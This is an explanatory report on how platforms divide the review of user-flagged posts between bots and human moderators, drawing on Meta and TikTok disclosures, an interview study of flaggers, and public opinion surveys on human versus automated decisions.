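# How users think human moderators and bots should share the review of flagged content

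## What happens to a post after a user flags it?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform removes, hides or leaves alone. Most large platforms have a button, often labelled "report", that lets a user (the flagger) ask the company to review a post or an account. This request is called a flag. It may go to a human moderator, a paid worker or volunteer who decides whether the post breaks the platform's rules. It may also go to a bot, which here means any automated system that reviews posts, from a list of banned words to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that runs chatbots. The biggest platforms use both human moderators and bots.

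Users make two main arguments about how people and bots should share the review of flagged posts: bots can spare human moderators from disturbing material, and people must catch the mistakes bots make. Both arguments depend on how the review works in practice, which few users have seen.

### From the flag to the appeal

In an invented example, Dave misses a penalty in an amateur football match, somebody posts the video, and a teammate comments, "I'm going to kill you, Dave." A stranger reads this as a threat and flags it.

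A user who flags a post has to explain the problem through the platform's form, which may allow little detail. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called flags "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video service of the time, a user could click once and give no reason. YouTube had menus, sub-menus and a 500-character text box. Even the longer forms gave users no way to mark a post as troubling but worth keeping. The category a user chooses can determine how soon the platform reviews the post. YouTube, for example, immediately reviewed flags about sexual content involving minors. More recently, Meta (2026), the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, has launched a support chatbot that accepts reports of problematic posts and shows users their options for appeal.

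Software then sorts the flags. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation sends each post to reviewers who know the subject and the language. Pre-screening also happens at this stage, when a bot reviews the flags first, settles some, and passes the rest to human moderators. The bot typically produces a confidence score, which is the estimated likelihood that the post breaks a particular rule, and the platform compares the score with preset thresholds. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes anything that scores above 0.95 for threats, closes the flag without action below 0.10, and sends everything in between to human moderators. A crude bot that reacts to the word "kill" might give the comment to Dave 0.97, and the platform would remove it within seconds. A better bot that considers the laughing replies might give it 0.40, and the comment would join the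 queue for human review.

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same arrangement without giving numbers. The company's systems may remove a post when they are nearly certain that it breaks a rule, and less certain cases go to review teams. A flagged post may never reach a human reviewer. In a November 2024 account of its review queue, Meta said that when its technology can analyse a reported post, the technology automatically acts on it or takes no action. By the spring of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was also using LLMs to take posts out of human review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule.

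Meta ranks the remaining posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate a policy, rather than by order of arrival. A comment that thirty people have seen under a video of an amateur match will be near the bottom of the queue. Crawford and Gillespie listed only three choices for a human moderator who reaches a post, which were to approve, deny or escalate.

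The next step is to notify users of the decision. TikTok said in a filing with California's attorney general that it tells people when it removes their content, gives the reason and lets them appeal, which means asking the platform to reconsider. Flaggers can follow the outcome of their report in the app. Platforms vary in how well they notify users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to send timely notices of decisions that include the options for redress. The accounting firm KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audits and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on this duty, the worst result for any single provision.

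The review can go wrong in two ways. If the platform takes down the comment to Dave, that is a wrongful removal (a false positive), because the comment broke no rule. The second kind of error is a missed violation (a false negative). For example, a woman posts a photo of her new flat, and a former partner who has been following her writes, "Nice street. See you soon." She flags the comment as intimidation, which the rules forbid, but the platform leaves it up because the words look friendly.

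Users' flags can lead a platform to remove a post wrongly as easily as they can alert it to a harmful post it missed. Crawford and Gillespie open with a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders* in which two men kiss. Several Facebook users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row.

A platform can trade wrongful removals for missed threats, or the reverse, by moving its thresholds. If it raises the threshold for automatic removal from 0.95 to 0.99, more jokes stay up. A real threat that scores 0.97 would then need a moderator to review it, and may stay up if none is available.

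### Five ways to divide the work

The same steps allow quite different divisions of labour.

| Division | What the bot does | What the human moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| Bot alone | Decides every flag | Nothing in individual cases |
| Human alone | Nothing, or only sorts the queue | Decides every flag |
| Bot first, human second | Settles the clear cases | Decides the rest |
| Bot as adviser | Supplies a score or an opinion | Decides, with that advice in view |
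| Human only on appeal | Makes every first decision | Reconsiders when a user objects |

The last three all allow human oversight, meaning that people check bots' decisions and can reverse them, but they involve people at different points. Under "bot first, human second", moderators see the cases the bot was unsure about. A mistake the bot made with a score of 0.99 never reaches them unless someone appeals or the platform also checks a sample of the confident decisions. If people handle only appeals, they review a decision only when a user notices it, disagrees with it and takes the trouble to say so. The teammate whose joke disappeared may well do that, but the woman whose flag led to nothing may conclude that complaining again is pointless.

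An adviser can also review a post after another system or a person has assessed it. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, notes that Meta's changes of January 2025 included using LLMs to give "a second opinion on some content". Platforms mix these divisions of work. A company may let a bot act alone on spam, send hate speech to people after pre-screening and keep a human for appeals against account bans, so asking whether a platform uses humans or bots is rarely useful.

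### Why platforms automate, and what the flagger can see

The most obvious reason is volume. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads. Automated systems detected and removed 178 million of those (97%), and TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million videos.

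When the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, began a study of the company's practices after October 2021, Meta told the Board it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. A person who spent thirty seconds on each could review 960 in an eight-hour shift without a break. Meta would have needed more than 100,000 people working every day to review them all, not counting appeals or second reviews. The Board noted that even at 99% accuracy, the company would make a million mistakes a day.

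The strain on moderators is a second reason, and researchers have long cited it alongside the first. In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) pointed to both the number of posts and the burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress among moderators. They expected automatic detection to relieve only part of the burden. Cost is another reason, though companies say less about it.

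Users who flag a post can't see any of this. Crawford and Gillespie observed in 2014 that flaggers can only presume their report has joined a queue, to be handled by a person, an algorithm or some combination of the two. Facebook was the most open platform at the time, with a dashboard where flaggers could check the status of each complaint and even cancel it. But a status such as "We reviewed your report" doesn't show whether the reviewer was a bot, a person, or a bot whose output a person approved in two seconds.

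Even the company can't always say clearly whether a human or a bot decided what happened to a post. Meta trains its software on its reviewers' decisions, so a bot that acts alone is applying patterns from millions of earlier human judgments. Software also chooses and ranks the posts that human reviewers read, even when a reviewer makes the decision alone. Users who flag posts have had to piece together their beliefs about this process from limited information.

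Crawford and Gillespie also explained why a platform might accept a signal that carries so little information. Flags provide it with volunteers who find bad posts. They also help it justify contentious decisions, because it can claim to be acting for its community when it removes or keeps a post. Neither use requires the platform to tell the community how it reached its decision.

### How Meta and TikTok split the work now

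Software has moderated posts for a long time. According to Bernard, platforms have used machine-learning classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort posts into categories, since around 2016. In 2025 and 2026, LLMs began to take over cases that platforms used to send to people.

In January 2025 Meta announced that its bots would concentrate on searching for illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. It also raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing content and, in some cases, required several layers of review. Meta reported that in the first quarter of 2025 it was already acting on less content across a range of policy areas, and finding a smaller share of it before a user did. Quint et al. (2026) describe this as user reporting becoming central again after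 years of investment in automation. Most people do not report posts, however. A German survey they cite found that 34% of the general population had reported content to a platform.

So Meta came to depend more on flags for everyday abuse. Over the following year it also began reducing the number of people who might read them. In December 2025 it said better models would mean less human review in areas it could easily automate. In March 2026 it said it would deploy more advanced AI over several years and cut its use of outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology, which is close to the first of the users' two arguments. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions,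 such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) calls the goal "AI-first enforcement" and promises to switch only where a system has consistently beaten the existing methods in tests.

The pace appears to have been faster than "several years" suggests. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted AI to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise online's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), says that contractors would lose work first. Insiders told the newspaper that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and cited internal tests in which the models made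 fewer errors than people.

By November some of Meta's own moderation staff had gone too. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s Aisha Down, who heard from an employee about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. An employee quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) said that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help, especially with a nuanced case. Meta replied that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. Both can be true, because being able to appeal does not guarantee that a person will read the appeal, or read it soon. The employees are unnamed, and the cuts to some teams do not show how large the cuts were across the company.

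TikTok had 3,738 human moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). All of that drop came before 2026, and the total then rose by 64 from the previous half-year. Over the same six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review.

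That percentage measures the automated share of removals, not the chance that a bot will decide a user's flag, and most removals happen before any user reports the post. Social Media Today gives the automated share for the second half of 2025 as 93.8%, which leaves 6.2% in which a person took part. Another Social Media Today report says 96.3% of removals came before any user report, which leaves 3.7% that followed one. If the two percentages cover the same removals, human moderators could have handled every flagged post that came down, or none of them. Neither percentage includes flagged posts that stayed up. TikTok says it reviews 88.7% of flagged content within 24 hours, but "reviews" could mean review by a person or a bot.

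## How do people who flag posts think the reviewing should be shared?

Someone who flags a video on TikTok cannot tell from the company's figures whether a person will ever look at it. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed people in a similar position on other platforms, asking what they thought happened to a flag once it was sent and how human moderators and bots should divide the work. Five participants liked the idea of bots reviewing disturbing posts to reduce the strain on people. Two wanted people to look for whatever the software missed, and one of those two thought the system needed both people and bots.

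The numbers are very small, and they come from a passage that the researchers mostly cut when they revised the study. But the interviews show how people who flag posts form these views, which opinion polls rarely do.

### The people in the study

Zhang and colleagues advertised for interview participants on Twitter, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor and the classified-ads site Craigslist. On an application form, people answered questions about which sites they used, what toxic content they had seen, whether they had flagged a post in the past week and how platforms could improve flagging. They could also attach a screenshot of something they had flagged. The researchers favoured applicants from marginalised groups, such as Black and LGBTQ+ users, because these users are more likely to face abuse online. Every participant had flagged something in the month before the interview.

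The first version of the study draws on 22 interviews, and the latest, from December 2024, draws on 25. Of those 25 people, 16 were Black, four white, three Asian, one Native American and one Middle Eastern. Eighteen lived in the United States, two in Canada and five in western Europe. They included a carpenter, a nurse, an Uber driver and a 53-year-old professor, who was the only participant over 35.

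This group can describe well what flagging is like. One participant, a digital content producer, said that queer people, trans people, people of colour and women "will regularly encounter really heinous comments", and so end up flagging more. But the group is a poor basis for estimating what most users think, and it leaves out anyone who never flags or who gave up long ago because nothing happened.

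The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The interviewers asked first about a post the participant had flagged, then about how flagging works. According to the first version, they also asked about the balance between automated and human moderation. They showed no flagging screens, to avoid tying the conversation to one platform. Most participants talked about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, so a remark about "bots" could refer to any of them.

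The interviews also took place before Twitter became X in July 2023 and before Meta began using large language models on its review queues, so no participant was describing those models.

### What they thought happened to their flags

Participants had seen the form and perhaps an automated thank-you, and they came up with their own explanations for the rest of the process. Researchers call these explanations of how a hidden system works "folk theories."

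In the simplest theory, bots do all the reviewing. P2, a fashion designer (the study identifies participants by number), thought that flagging was "controlled by a robot service". In the first version, P3, the professor, and P20, a nurse, also guessed that bots might do all the work. P20 said platforms might employ moderators, but thought "they don't really do anything", except perhaps write the stock messages that bots send.

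Most participants gave human moderators a bigger role than bots. Some thought moderators applied the platform's policies more or less mechanically, while others thought they judged how harmful a post was and what should happen to the account behind it. Participants most often described pre-screening to Zhang and colleagues, though they did not use that word. In this arrangement, bots go through the flagged posts in bulk, ignore some and send the rest to human moderators.

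P22, a recent graduate, also thought people reviewed posts after the software, but only to "confirm" or "quality check" its decisions, because he expected the volume to be too great for them to do more. P17, an accountant, thought an "AI" set the order of review based on a post's comments and the accounts interacting with it.

*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a proposal for redesigning online reporting systems, notes that platforms handle reports in widely different ways. Each of these theories is therefore probably true somewhere. P2's theory of a robot service would be right about a flag that Meta's software settles alone but wrong about one that it passes on to a human moderator. Two users with opposite theories could both be right about their own flags, even on the same platform.

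The range of theories is better established than the number of people who held each one, because the two versions differ on who believed what. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues name P2 and P7 as the participants who were confident that platforms fully automate removal decisions. They list P20, who in the earlier version doubted that moderators do anything, among those who thought people investigate posts and decide. They no longer mention P3 in this part. The researchers may have changed their minds after rereading the transcripts, or P20 may have expressed both ideas in the same interview. The later version also seems to contain simple errors. It prints nearly the same complaint about a week without action twice, attributed first to P2 and then to P16. The second time, the complaint is about Twitter, which is not among the platforms listed for P16.

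### How silence came to look like a bot

P3 and P20 concluded that bots were in charge and no person was involved because the platforms had done little or nothing about posts they had flagged. Their experience was common. Six of the first 22 participants had heard nothing at all after flagging. P2 had received an automated acknowledgement at once and then waited about a week without seeing any action.

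An instant thank-you followed by silence is weak evidence that no person reviewed a flagged post. The user would hear nothing more whether a moderator read the post and found no violation, a bot closed the case, or the flag was still in a queue. The instant thank-you shows only that software sends the thank-yous.

Other participants explained the same silence without mentioning bots. P12, a student, guessed that YouTube never followed up with her because it "must get hundreds and hundreds of reports". P16, an engineer, suspected that platforms leave offensive posts up because they bring in traffic. P20 also thought that platforms offer the flag button mainly to make users feel they have a say. This is close to Crawford and Gillespie's argument that flags help a platform justify its decisions.

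A flagged post can disappear for the person who flagged it while everybody else still sees it, so participants could also mistake a disappearance for a removal. P6, P12 and P17 assumed that a platform had removed the posts they flagged because the posts stopped appearing in their feeds. P4, a PhD researcher in France, suspected that Twitter might automatically block a flagged account for the person who flagged it, which would leave her unable to find out what had happened to the account. Zhang and colleagues list this blocking as X's practice in their later version.

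People whose posts are flagged seem to guess differently. In a study by West (2018), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, users whose posts a platform had taken down tended to blame other users for flagging them, or a group of human moderators. People may think humans are responsible when a platform acts against them, and a machine when it fails to act for them. This is only a guess, because the two studies recruited different people and asked different questions.

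Five of the first 22 participants said that being ignored made them less likely to flag again, and P1, the content producer, had started to "pick and choose". More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues found that many participants were open to automation, especially after their flags had brought little response. A bot that does something may sound like an improvement to people who think nobody is reading their reports.

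### What they wanted instead

Zhang and colleagues report preferences for how bots and moderators should work from only seven of the first 22 participants. The other fifteen may have had no view, or the text may have left their views out. The table lists each preference next to what the same person thought was already happening, where either version reports it.

| Participant | Who they thought reviews flags | What they wanted |
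|---|---|---|
| P3, professor | Possibly bots alone | Bots to reduce the strain on people |
| P16, engineer | No view reported | Bots to reduce the strain, by doing the initial reviews |
| P17, accountant | An "AI" sets the order of review | Bots to reduce the strain on people |
| P18, sales agent | Human moderators make the larger judgments | People to catch what the "AI" misses, with both at work |
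| P19, manager | People decide whether posts come down | Bots to reduce the strain on people |
| P21, assistant | No clear view reported | Bots to reduce the strain on people |
| P22, recent graduate | People only confirm automated decisions | People to catch what the "AI" misses |

Users' beliefs about how flagged posts are reviewed were a poor guide to how they wanted the reviewing done. P3 suspected that bots already did everything and still saw a case for using them. P19 thought that people made the decisions and wanted bots to relieve them. P22 imagined that moderators approved the software's output, but would have preferred them to look for what it had missed.

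The two preferences conflict less than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because they come from different worries. The five were thinking at least partly about the person who has to watch the video, while P18 and P22 were thinking about whether the decision is right. Somebody could easily hold both views, and P18 came close to doing so when he said that the system needs a combined effort.

Bots and moderators can also work one after the other. Suppose two posts are flagged. The first is a video of a beating that the platform has already removed many times. A bot recognises the copy and removes it, so no moderator has to watch it. The second is the comment from a former partner, "Nice street. See you soon." The bot finds nothing wrong with the words and passes the flag to a moderator, who can look at the earlier messages between the former partners. This handles the first flag as the five wanted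 and the second as P18 and P22 wanted.

This works only if the bot passes the second flag on to a person. In the sequence participants commonly described, the bot also decides which flags to ignore, and it may well ignore this one because the flagged text is two friendly sentences. P18 and P22 would then get what they asked for only through spot checks or an appeal that reaches a person.

Posts that are both disturbing and difficult to judge are a harder case for the combination. Footage of an air strike, for example, may be evidence of a crime or a celebration of it. If a person has to decide which, they have to watch it, whatever order the steps come in. Zhang and colleagues report nothing from their participants about posts like this.

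### How much weight the five and the two can bear

The only evidence for the first preference is one sentence of paraphrase, in which Zhang and colleagues write that five participants "speculated" that using bots to reduce the strain on moderators "might be preferable and more efficient". They quote none of the five on this. The sentence also combines two reasons, so we can't tell whether all five cared about the moderators or whether some mainly wanted faster decisions. The interviewers themselves brought up the balance between people and bots, so participants may have first thought about it during the call. Saying that you want to protect workers from horrible images also makes a good impression on a researcher, whether or not you would accept more mistakes in return. Zhang and colleagues mention that participants may have wanted to look good, but only in connection with admitting to misusing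 flags.

Five against two also doesn't measure how popular each view is. The counts are shaky even within the study, because P17 is listed as answering both yes and no on whether some categories of flag should come before others.

The December 2024 version omits the five, as well as P18's and P22's remarks about the limits of automation. Its description of the interviews no longer mentions the question about automated and human moderation. Zhang and colleagues kept P16's idea that bots could do the initial reviews of flagged content, but moved it to a passage on how tiring flagging is, where the bots relieve users as well as moderators. This remark is more useful than the original sentence because it specifies the stage at which the bot would work. They give no reason for the cut, but they had restructured the paper around what happens before, during and after a flag, and an abstract question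 about the ideal division may no longer have fit.

The same version ends with a recommendation that human oversight stay central to flag review, "given the greater trust users tend to place in human review". That may be true of users in general, but the reported interviews give little support for it, so the recommendation is best read as the researchers' own view. Some participants were uneasy about human moderators. P5, an editor, worried that someone with bad intentions could pass a background check and get an entry-level job as a moderator.

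A published version might have settled some of this, but Jhaver (2025), in a CV posted that June, still listed the paper as under review at a human-computer interaction journal. The December 2024 text is therefore the closest to a final version, and it does not report how many users wanted bots or people to do the reviewing.

### Reasons that concern the flagger

Neither protecting moderators nor catching mistakes covers everything participants said that bears on who should review a flag. Some of it was about themselves.

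P25, one of the three people added for the later version, found the forms too laborious. She wished she could "just click a button" and have an algorithm or other software check whether the post met the platform's requirements, with an optional comment box. Her argument for bots is that they would save flaggers effort, not that they would protect moderators' health. Such a system would suit a flagger who is sure that the post is bad and doesn't want to find the right category for it.

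Privacy is also a concern. P21 disliked moderators or other staff seeing her information, but reassured herself that "these people are way too busy" to check every account. Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Wang and others on encrypted messaging services, where reporting abuse means showing somebody a private conversation. Users there decided how much to share based partly on how much they trusted the platform and the community's moderators. Having a human read the report can therefore be a drawback for the person flagging, though it does not follow that people would happily give the same messages to a bot.

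Participants also disagreed about which flags should be reviewed first, which platforms largely leave to software. Five wanted to rank flags by category. P1 and P9 would have put threats to life first, while P15 would have put racial discrimination first. Seven said that all flags should count equally. P20, a Black woman who had experienced both racism and sexism, could not see how anyone would rank one above the other. Participants were also split on whether some flaggers should get priority. Some favored celebrities and political leaders, others favored people with a good record of reporting, and seven of the first 22 participants wanted no one to get priority. A platform that uses a bot to sort flags still has to choose among these orders, and its users will not agree on one.

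These views reflected a division of work between users and the company. Fourteen of the first 22 participants thought that every user has some responsibility to flag. But as P12 put it, "the responsibility of taking action towards it is of the platforms". Participants knew that platforms already have moderators and software, and thought platforms should use both to find more bad posts without waiting for a flag. *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin, 2025) makes the related point that users report content because moderation does not catch every violation. People who flag have often just seen something they believe a bot failed to stop. This may partly explain why P18 and P22 talked about what the "AI" misses but not about harmless posts it might take down.

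### Asking where the bot comes in

Participants agreed more on wanting to know who reviews flagged posts than on whether it should be a person or a bot. P5 asked for more openness about "what does go to a real person". P3 wanted to know where decisions are automated and "what point there are humans", along with the overall policy, the percentages and the number of reports. Several people described something like parcel tracking, with a notice when the flag arrives, updates along the way and a final decision.

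They had practical reasons. Eight of the first 22 asked in some form how platforms decide what to take down, and seven asked why it takes so long. The answer to the second question depends on the answer to the first. A week's wait makes some sense if a moderator has to read the post, but very little if a bot decided on the first day. Users might also think it worth asking for a person to review the post if they knew that a bot had dismissed their flag, but let it go if they knew that a moderator had already read it.

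Zhang and colleagues recommend adding what designers call seams, places where an interface deliberately shows users how the system behind it works. They expect seams to help users understand a platform's limits, and perhaps to reduce misuse of flags. They did not build or test such an interface. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) later studied how flag design affects whether users find the process fair.

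A label such as "reviewed by a person" would answer P5's question only if it made clear when the person had confirmed a decision that software had already made, as in the case P22 imagined.

### Players who report their teammates

Online games have had report buttons for years. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Kou and Gui (2021), which found that players reported toxic behaviour but also reported teammates they blamed for losing a match, even though playing badly breaks no rule. Some players did this despite distrusting the reporting system.

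So a person may flag a post without trusting whoever reviews the flag. Three of the social media users, P2, P3 and P9, did this too. They expected platforms to ignore most flags, but each had flagged something within the past month. A large number of flags therefore doesn't show that users are content with a platform's reviewers, human or automated.

Because of the players' behaviour, the reviewer also has to consider whether the flagger has a fair complaint, as well as whether the post or player broke a rule. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and Chen in which fans of celebrities on the Chinese platform Weibo organised in public to report posts that criticised their idols. P5 had friends and colleagues whose accounts the platform suspended after hateful users joined together to report them for spam or some other invented offence.

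P4 believed that moderators might ignore a single flag but would act on several. A bot that works this way will treat a group of friends reporting a real threat much the same as a group of trolls reporting an innocent person. P5's story is a reason to have a human check before an account is removed, to protect the person who was flagged.

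## How many people want humans, bots or both to decide?

The clearest figures come from a November 2021 survey of American adults, published in Pew Research Center's *Mixed views about social media companies using algorithms to find false information*. A majority wanted a mix of people and computer programs to decide what is false on social media. About a fifth wanted mostly people to decide, and 6% wanted mostly programs.

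These figures are five years old and cover only false information. There appears to be no 2026 national poll in any country on whether people or bots should review flagged posts. The newest American poll on a similar question dates from January 2025, and respondents could not choose a mix of the two.

### Why so many wanted people involved

Few of Pew's respondents said they trusted human judgment more than software, though that would be the obvious reason to want human input. EMARKETER's *Attitudes Toward Whether Social Media Companies' AI Can Find False Information* (2022) records that Pew asked 10,260 adults how well companies' programs find false information compared with humans. Only 22% thought programs did worse, while 19% thought they did better. A quarter saw little difference, and about a third weren't sure. More than two-thirds of adults wanted some human input, so fewer than a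 third of those people can have thought programs were worse at the job.

The two questions differ slightly, which may explain part of this. One was about finding false information and the other was about deciding what is false. Somebody could think software is good at picking suspicious posts out of millions and still want a person to judge them. Or they might think people and programs make different mistakes, so using both catches more.

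In the same survey, 69% of respondents told Pew that the widespread use of these programs was definitely or probably causing companies to remove news and information wrongly, and 70% thought it was leading to political censorship. So a large part of the public believed that bots were making mistakes but wasn't confident that people would make fewer. The users' argument for human oversight still holds, because a moderator who is no more accurate than a bot overall can notice some of the bot's errors.

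People who had heard more about the programs also had firmer opinions. A third of those who had heard a lot thought the programs did worse than humans, compared with 14% of those who had heard nothing. The first group may well have heard news stories about mistakes and censorship, so their answers aren't necessarily better informed.

The answers also reflect what people think of the companies. Pew found that 72% had little or no confidence in social media companies to use such programs appropriately. A person who distrusts Facebook may distrust its software for that reason alone, but Facebook would also hire and train the human moderators.

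Republicans were far more critical of the programs than Democrats were. The gap was 28 percentage points on political censorship, 26 on wrongful removal, and about 30 on whether the programs had been a bad idea for society. Pew mentions no party difference in its discussion of who should decide.

### What "a mix" leaves open

People who choose "a mix" could still disagree about who should decide almost every flag. One could want bots to settle every flag and people to hear appeals. Another could want a moderator to decide every case with a bot's score on the screen. A third could want bots to handle spam and people to handle everything else.

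The line between "a mix" and "mostly" programs is unclear too. TikTok's bots make most of its removals in the EU without human review. One respondent might call that a mix, because people handle the rest, and another might call it "mostly" programs.

The majority support for a mix doesn't show whether the public would support what Meta is doing now. Meta used both people and software in 2021 and will still use both under its "AI-first" plan. The changes are in how many decisions a person makes and whether a person can overrule the software, and Pew's question about a mix doesn't cover either.

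### False information and disturbing posts

A question about false information is also a poor test of the argument that bots can spare moderators from harm. Checking a false claim about a vaccine may be tedious, but it rarely upsets a moderator the way a video of a killing can. A respondent who wanted people to check facts might be happy to leave violent videos to a bot. Pew mentions "potential harm to the reviewers themselves" when it introduces the subject, but its reported results don't show whether respondents cared about this.

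Deciding whether a claim is false also takes skills that recognising a copy of a known video does not. A moderator often has to look outside the post, and the answer may change as new evidence comes in. False information is also unusually political, which probably explains much of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

People may weigh errors differently for false information and harmful content. When Pew asked whether companies should put accurate decisions or quick ones first, 69% chose accuracy, even if some false information stayed up for longer, and 28% chose speed. In January 2025, YouGov asked 1,156 American adults for *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025) which error would be worse. Leaving up a piece of harmful content was chosen by 62%, and removing a harmless one by 25%.

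Pew and YouGov offered different choices, so their results don't necessarily show that Americans changed their minds about wrongful removals and missed violations. Pew's respondents were accepting a delay, while YouGov's were considering a harmful post that never comes down. A person can consistently want a platform to take its time over a doubtful news story and to make sure that a threat is removed. A careful decision next week may come too late for the woman whose former partner writes "Nice street. See you soon".

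The preference for accuracy was also weaker in some groups. Speed was the priority for 38% of Democrats, compared with 18% of Republicans, and for 41% of Black adults, compared with 24% of White adults. Most of the flaggers Zhang and colleagues interviewed were Black, so their priorities may differ from those of the average American.

Pew's baseline may be out of date in another way. Brown's *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online* describes later Pew data in which support had fallen for restrictions on false information, whether by the government or by technology companies. People who no longer want platforms to remove false posts at all have little reason to care whether a bot or a person does it.

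### When a mix is not on offer

YouGov asked about rule-breaking content in general, which is closer to what people flag. It asked respondents to imagine their ideal platform and choose one approach to moderation. Two years earlier, for *Social Media Preferences* (2023), it had asked 1,000 adults the same question and also had them rate each approach separately.

| Approach | Rated good, March 2023 | Preferred, March 2023 | Preferred, January 2025 |
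|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators find and remove posts | 63% | 29% | 25% |
| Users report posts and moderators review them | 62% | 21% | 22% |
| Algorithms find and remove posts | 49% | 14% | 17% |
| Little or no moderation | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Not sure | – | 18% | 21% |

Human moderation came first both times, but with only a quarter of the vote in 2025. That figure understates support for human decisions, because the second approach also has a team of moderators judging each reported post. Together the two approaches drew 47%, against 17% for algorithms. The second approach is also the closest any of these polls comes to describing a flag, but it combines how a platform finds bad posts with who judges them. A person who wanted bots to search for violations and moderators to review flags would have had to give up one or the other.

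In the 2023 ratings, nearly half of respondents thought automated moderation would be good for a platform to have, but only 14% made it their first choice when they had to pick one. Since 63% also approved of human moderation, at least one in ten must have approved of both. Pre-screening might have appealed to many of them, but YouGov didn't offer it as an option.

Between the two polls, support for human moderation fell four points and support for automation rose three. With samples of this size, both changes could be due to chance, so they are not evidence that Americans are becoming more favorable to bots.

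Age made more difference. In 2025, 27% of adults under 30 preferred automated moderation, compared with 11% of those aged 45 to 64 and 12% of those over 65. Younger adults were also much keener on feeds arranged by an algorithm, so they may be more comfortable with software making choices. Even so, 53% of the under-30s chose one of the two approaches in which moderators decide.

Republicans and Democrats differed mainly on how much moderation there should be. Among Republicans, 23% favored little or no moderation, compared with 9% of Democrats. Support for automation was similarly low in both parties, at 15% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats.

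YouGov also asked about the review of flagged posts, though not about who does it. A majority (54%) thought companies give priority to requests from influential people or groups, while 24% thought they treat all requests equally. This suggests that many people who choose "human moderators" are imagining fairer ones than they think platforms have now.

### Newer surveys about who is responsible

Several large surveys ask which institution should moderate, rather than whether humans or bots should decide. Researchers at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich surveyed about 13,500 people in Australia, Brazil, South Africa, the United States and six European countries in October and November 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 35% thought platforms should bear the main responsibility for a safe environment,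 31% chose individual citizens and 30% chose governments.

Answers varied widely by country. In Sweden 39% put the responsibility mainly on individuals, compared with 17% in Germany. In Germany and France 37% chose government, compared with 14% in Slovakia. An American poll may therefore not be a reliable guide to what people elsewhere would say about bots. It is also hard to infer views on bots from these answers, since a respondent who holds the platform responsible may not mind whether it uses humans or bots.

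Respondents agreed much more about what platforms should remove than about who should decide. Across the ten countries, 79% wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence, and even in the United States, where support was lower, 63% did. Some of this contrast comes from the form of the questions, because a large majority is more likely when people are asked whether to remove something than when they choose among several possible decision-makers.

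Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that platforms were the clear favourite for this role in a 2024 study in eight countries, including Argentina, Japan and South Korea. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* reports that 48% of Americans supported "community notes", which users write and rate, while 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported professional fact-checking. Fact-checkers may use software to choose which posts to check.

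A more recent survey, part of the EU's regular Eurobarometer polling, covered 25,904 people in all 27 member states in June 2026, the Italian news agency AgenSIR (2026) reported. Respondents' top priorities for tackling false or misleading information were tougher sanctions for illegal content (44%) and stronger rules for platforms (40%), according to EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Both priorities concern the law, and a platform could comply with stronger rules using people, bots or both.

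### Who gets the final say

The best recent evidence on whether people will let software make the final decision comes from areas other than content moderation. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, surveyed 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Its report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, covers five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure.

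Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision in any of the five cases without human supervision. More would let it help as long as it didn't make the final decision, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI used at all.

Pew found similar resistance in 2021, when 60% opposed letting algorithms make the final decision about which job applicants get another interview, and 64% opposed letting them make the final decision about parole. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so they can't show whether opposition has grown, but it has clearly persisted as chatbots have spread. By the summer of 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 48% of those who used AI every day still said they were worried about it.

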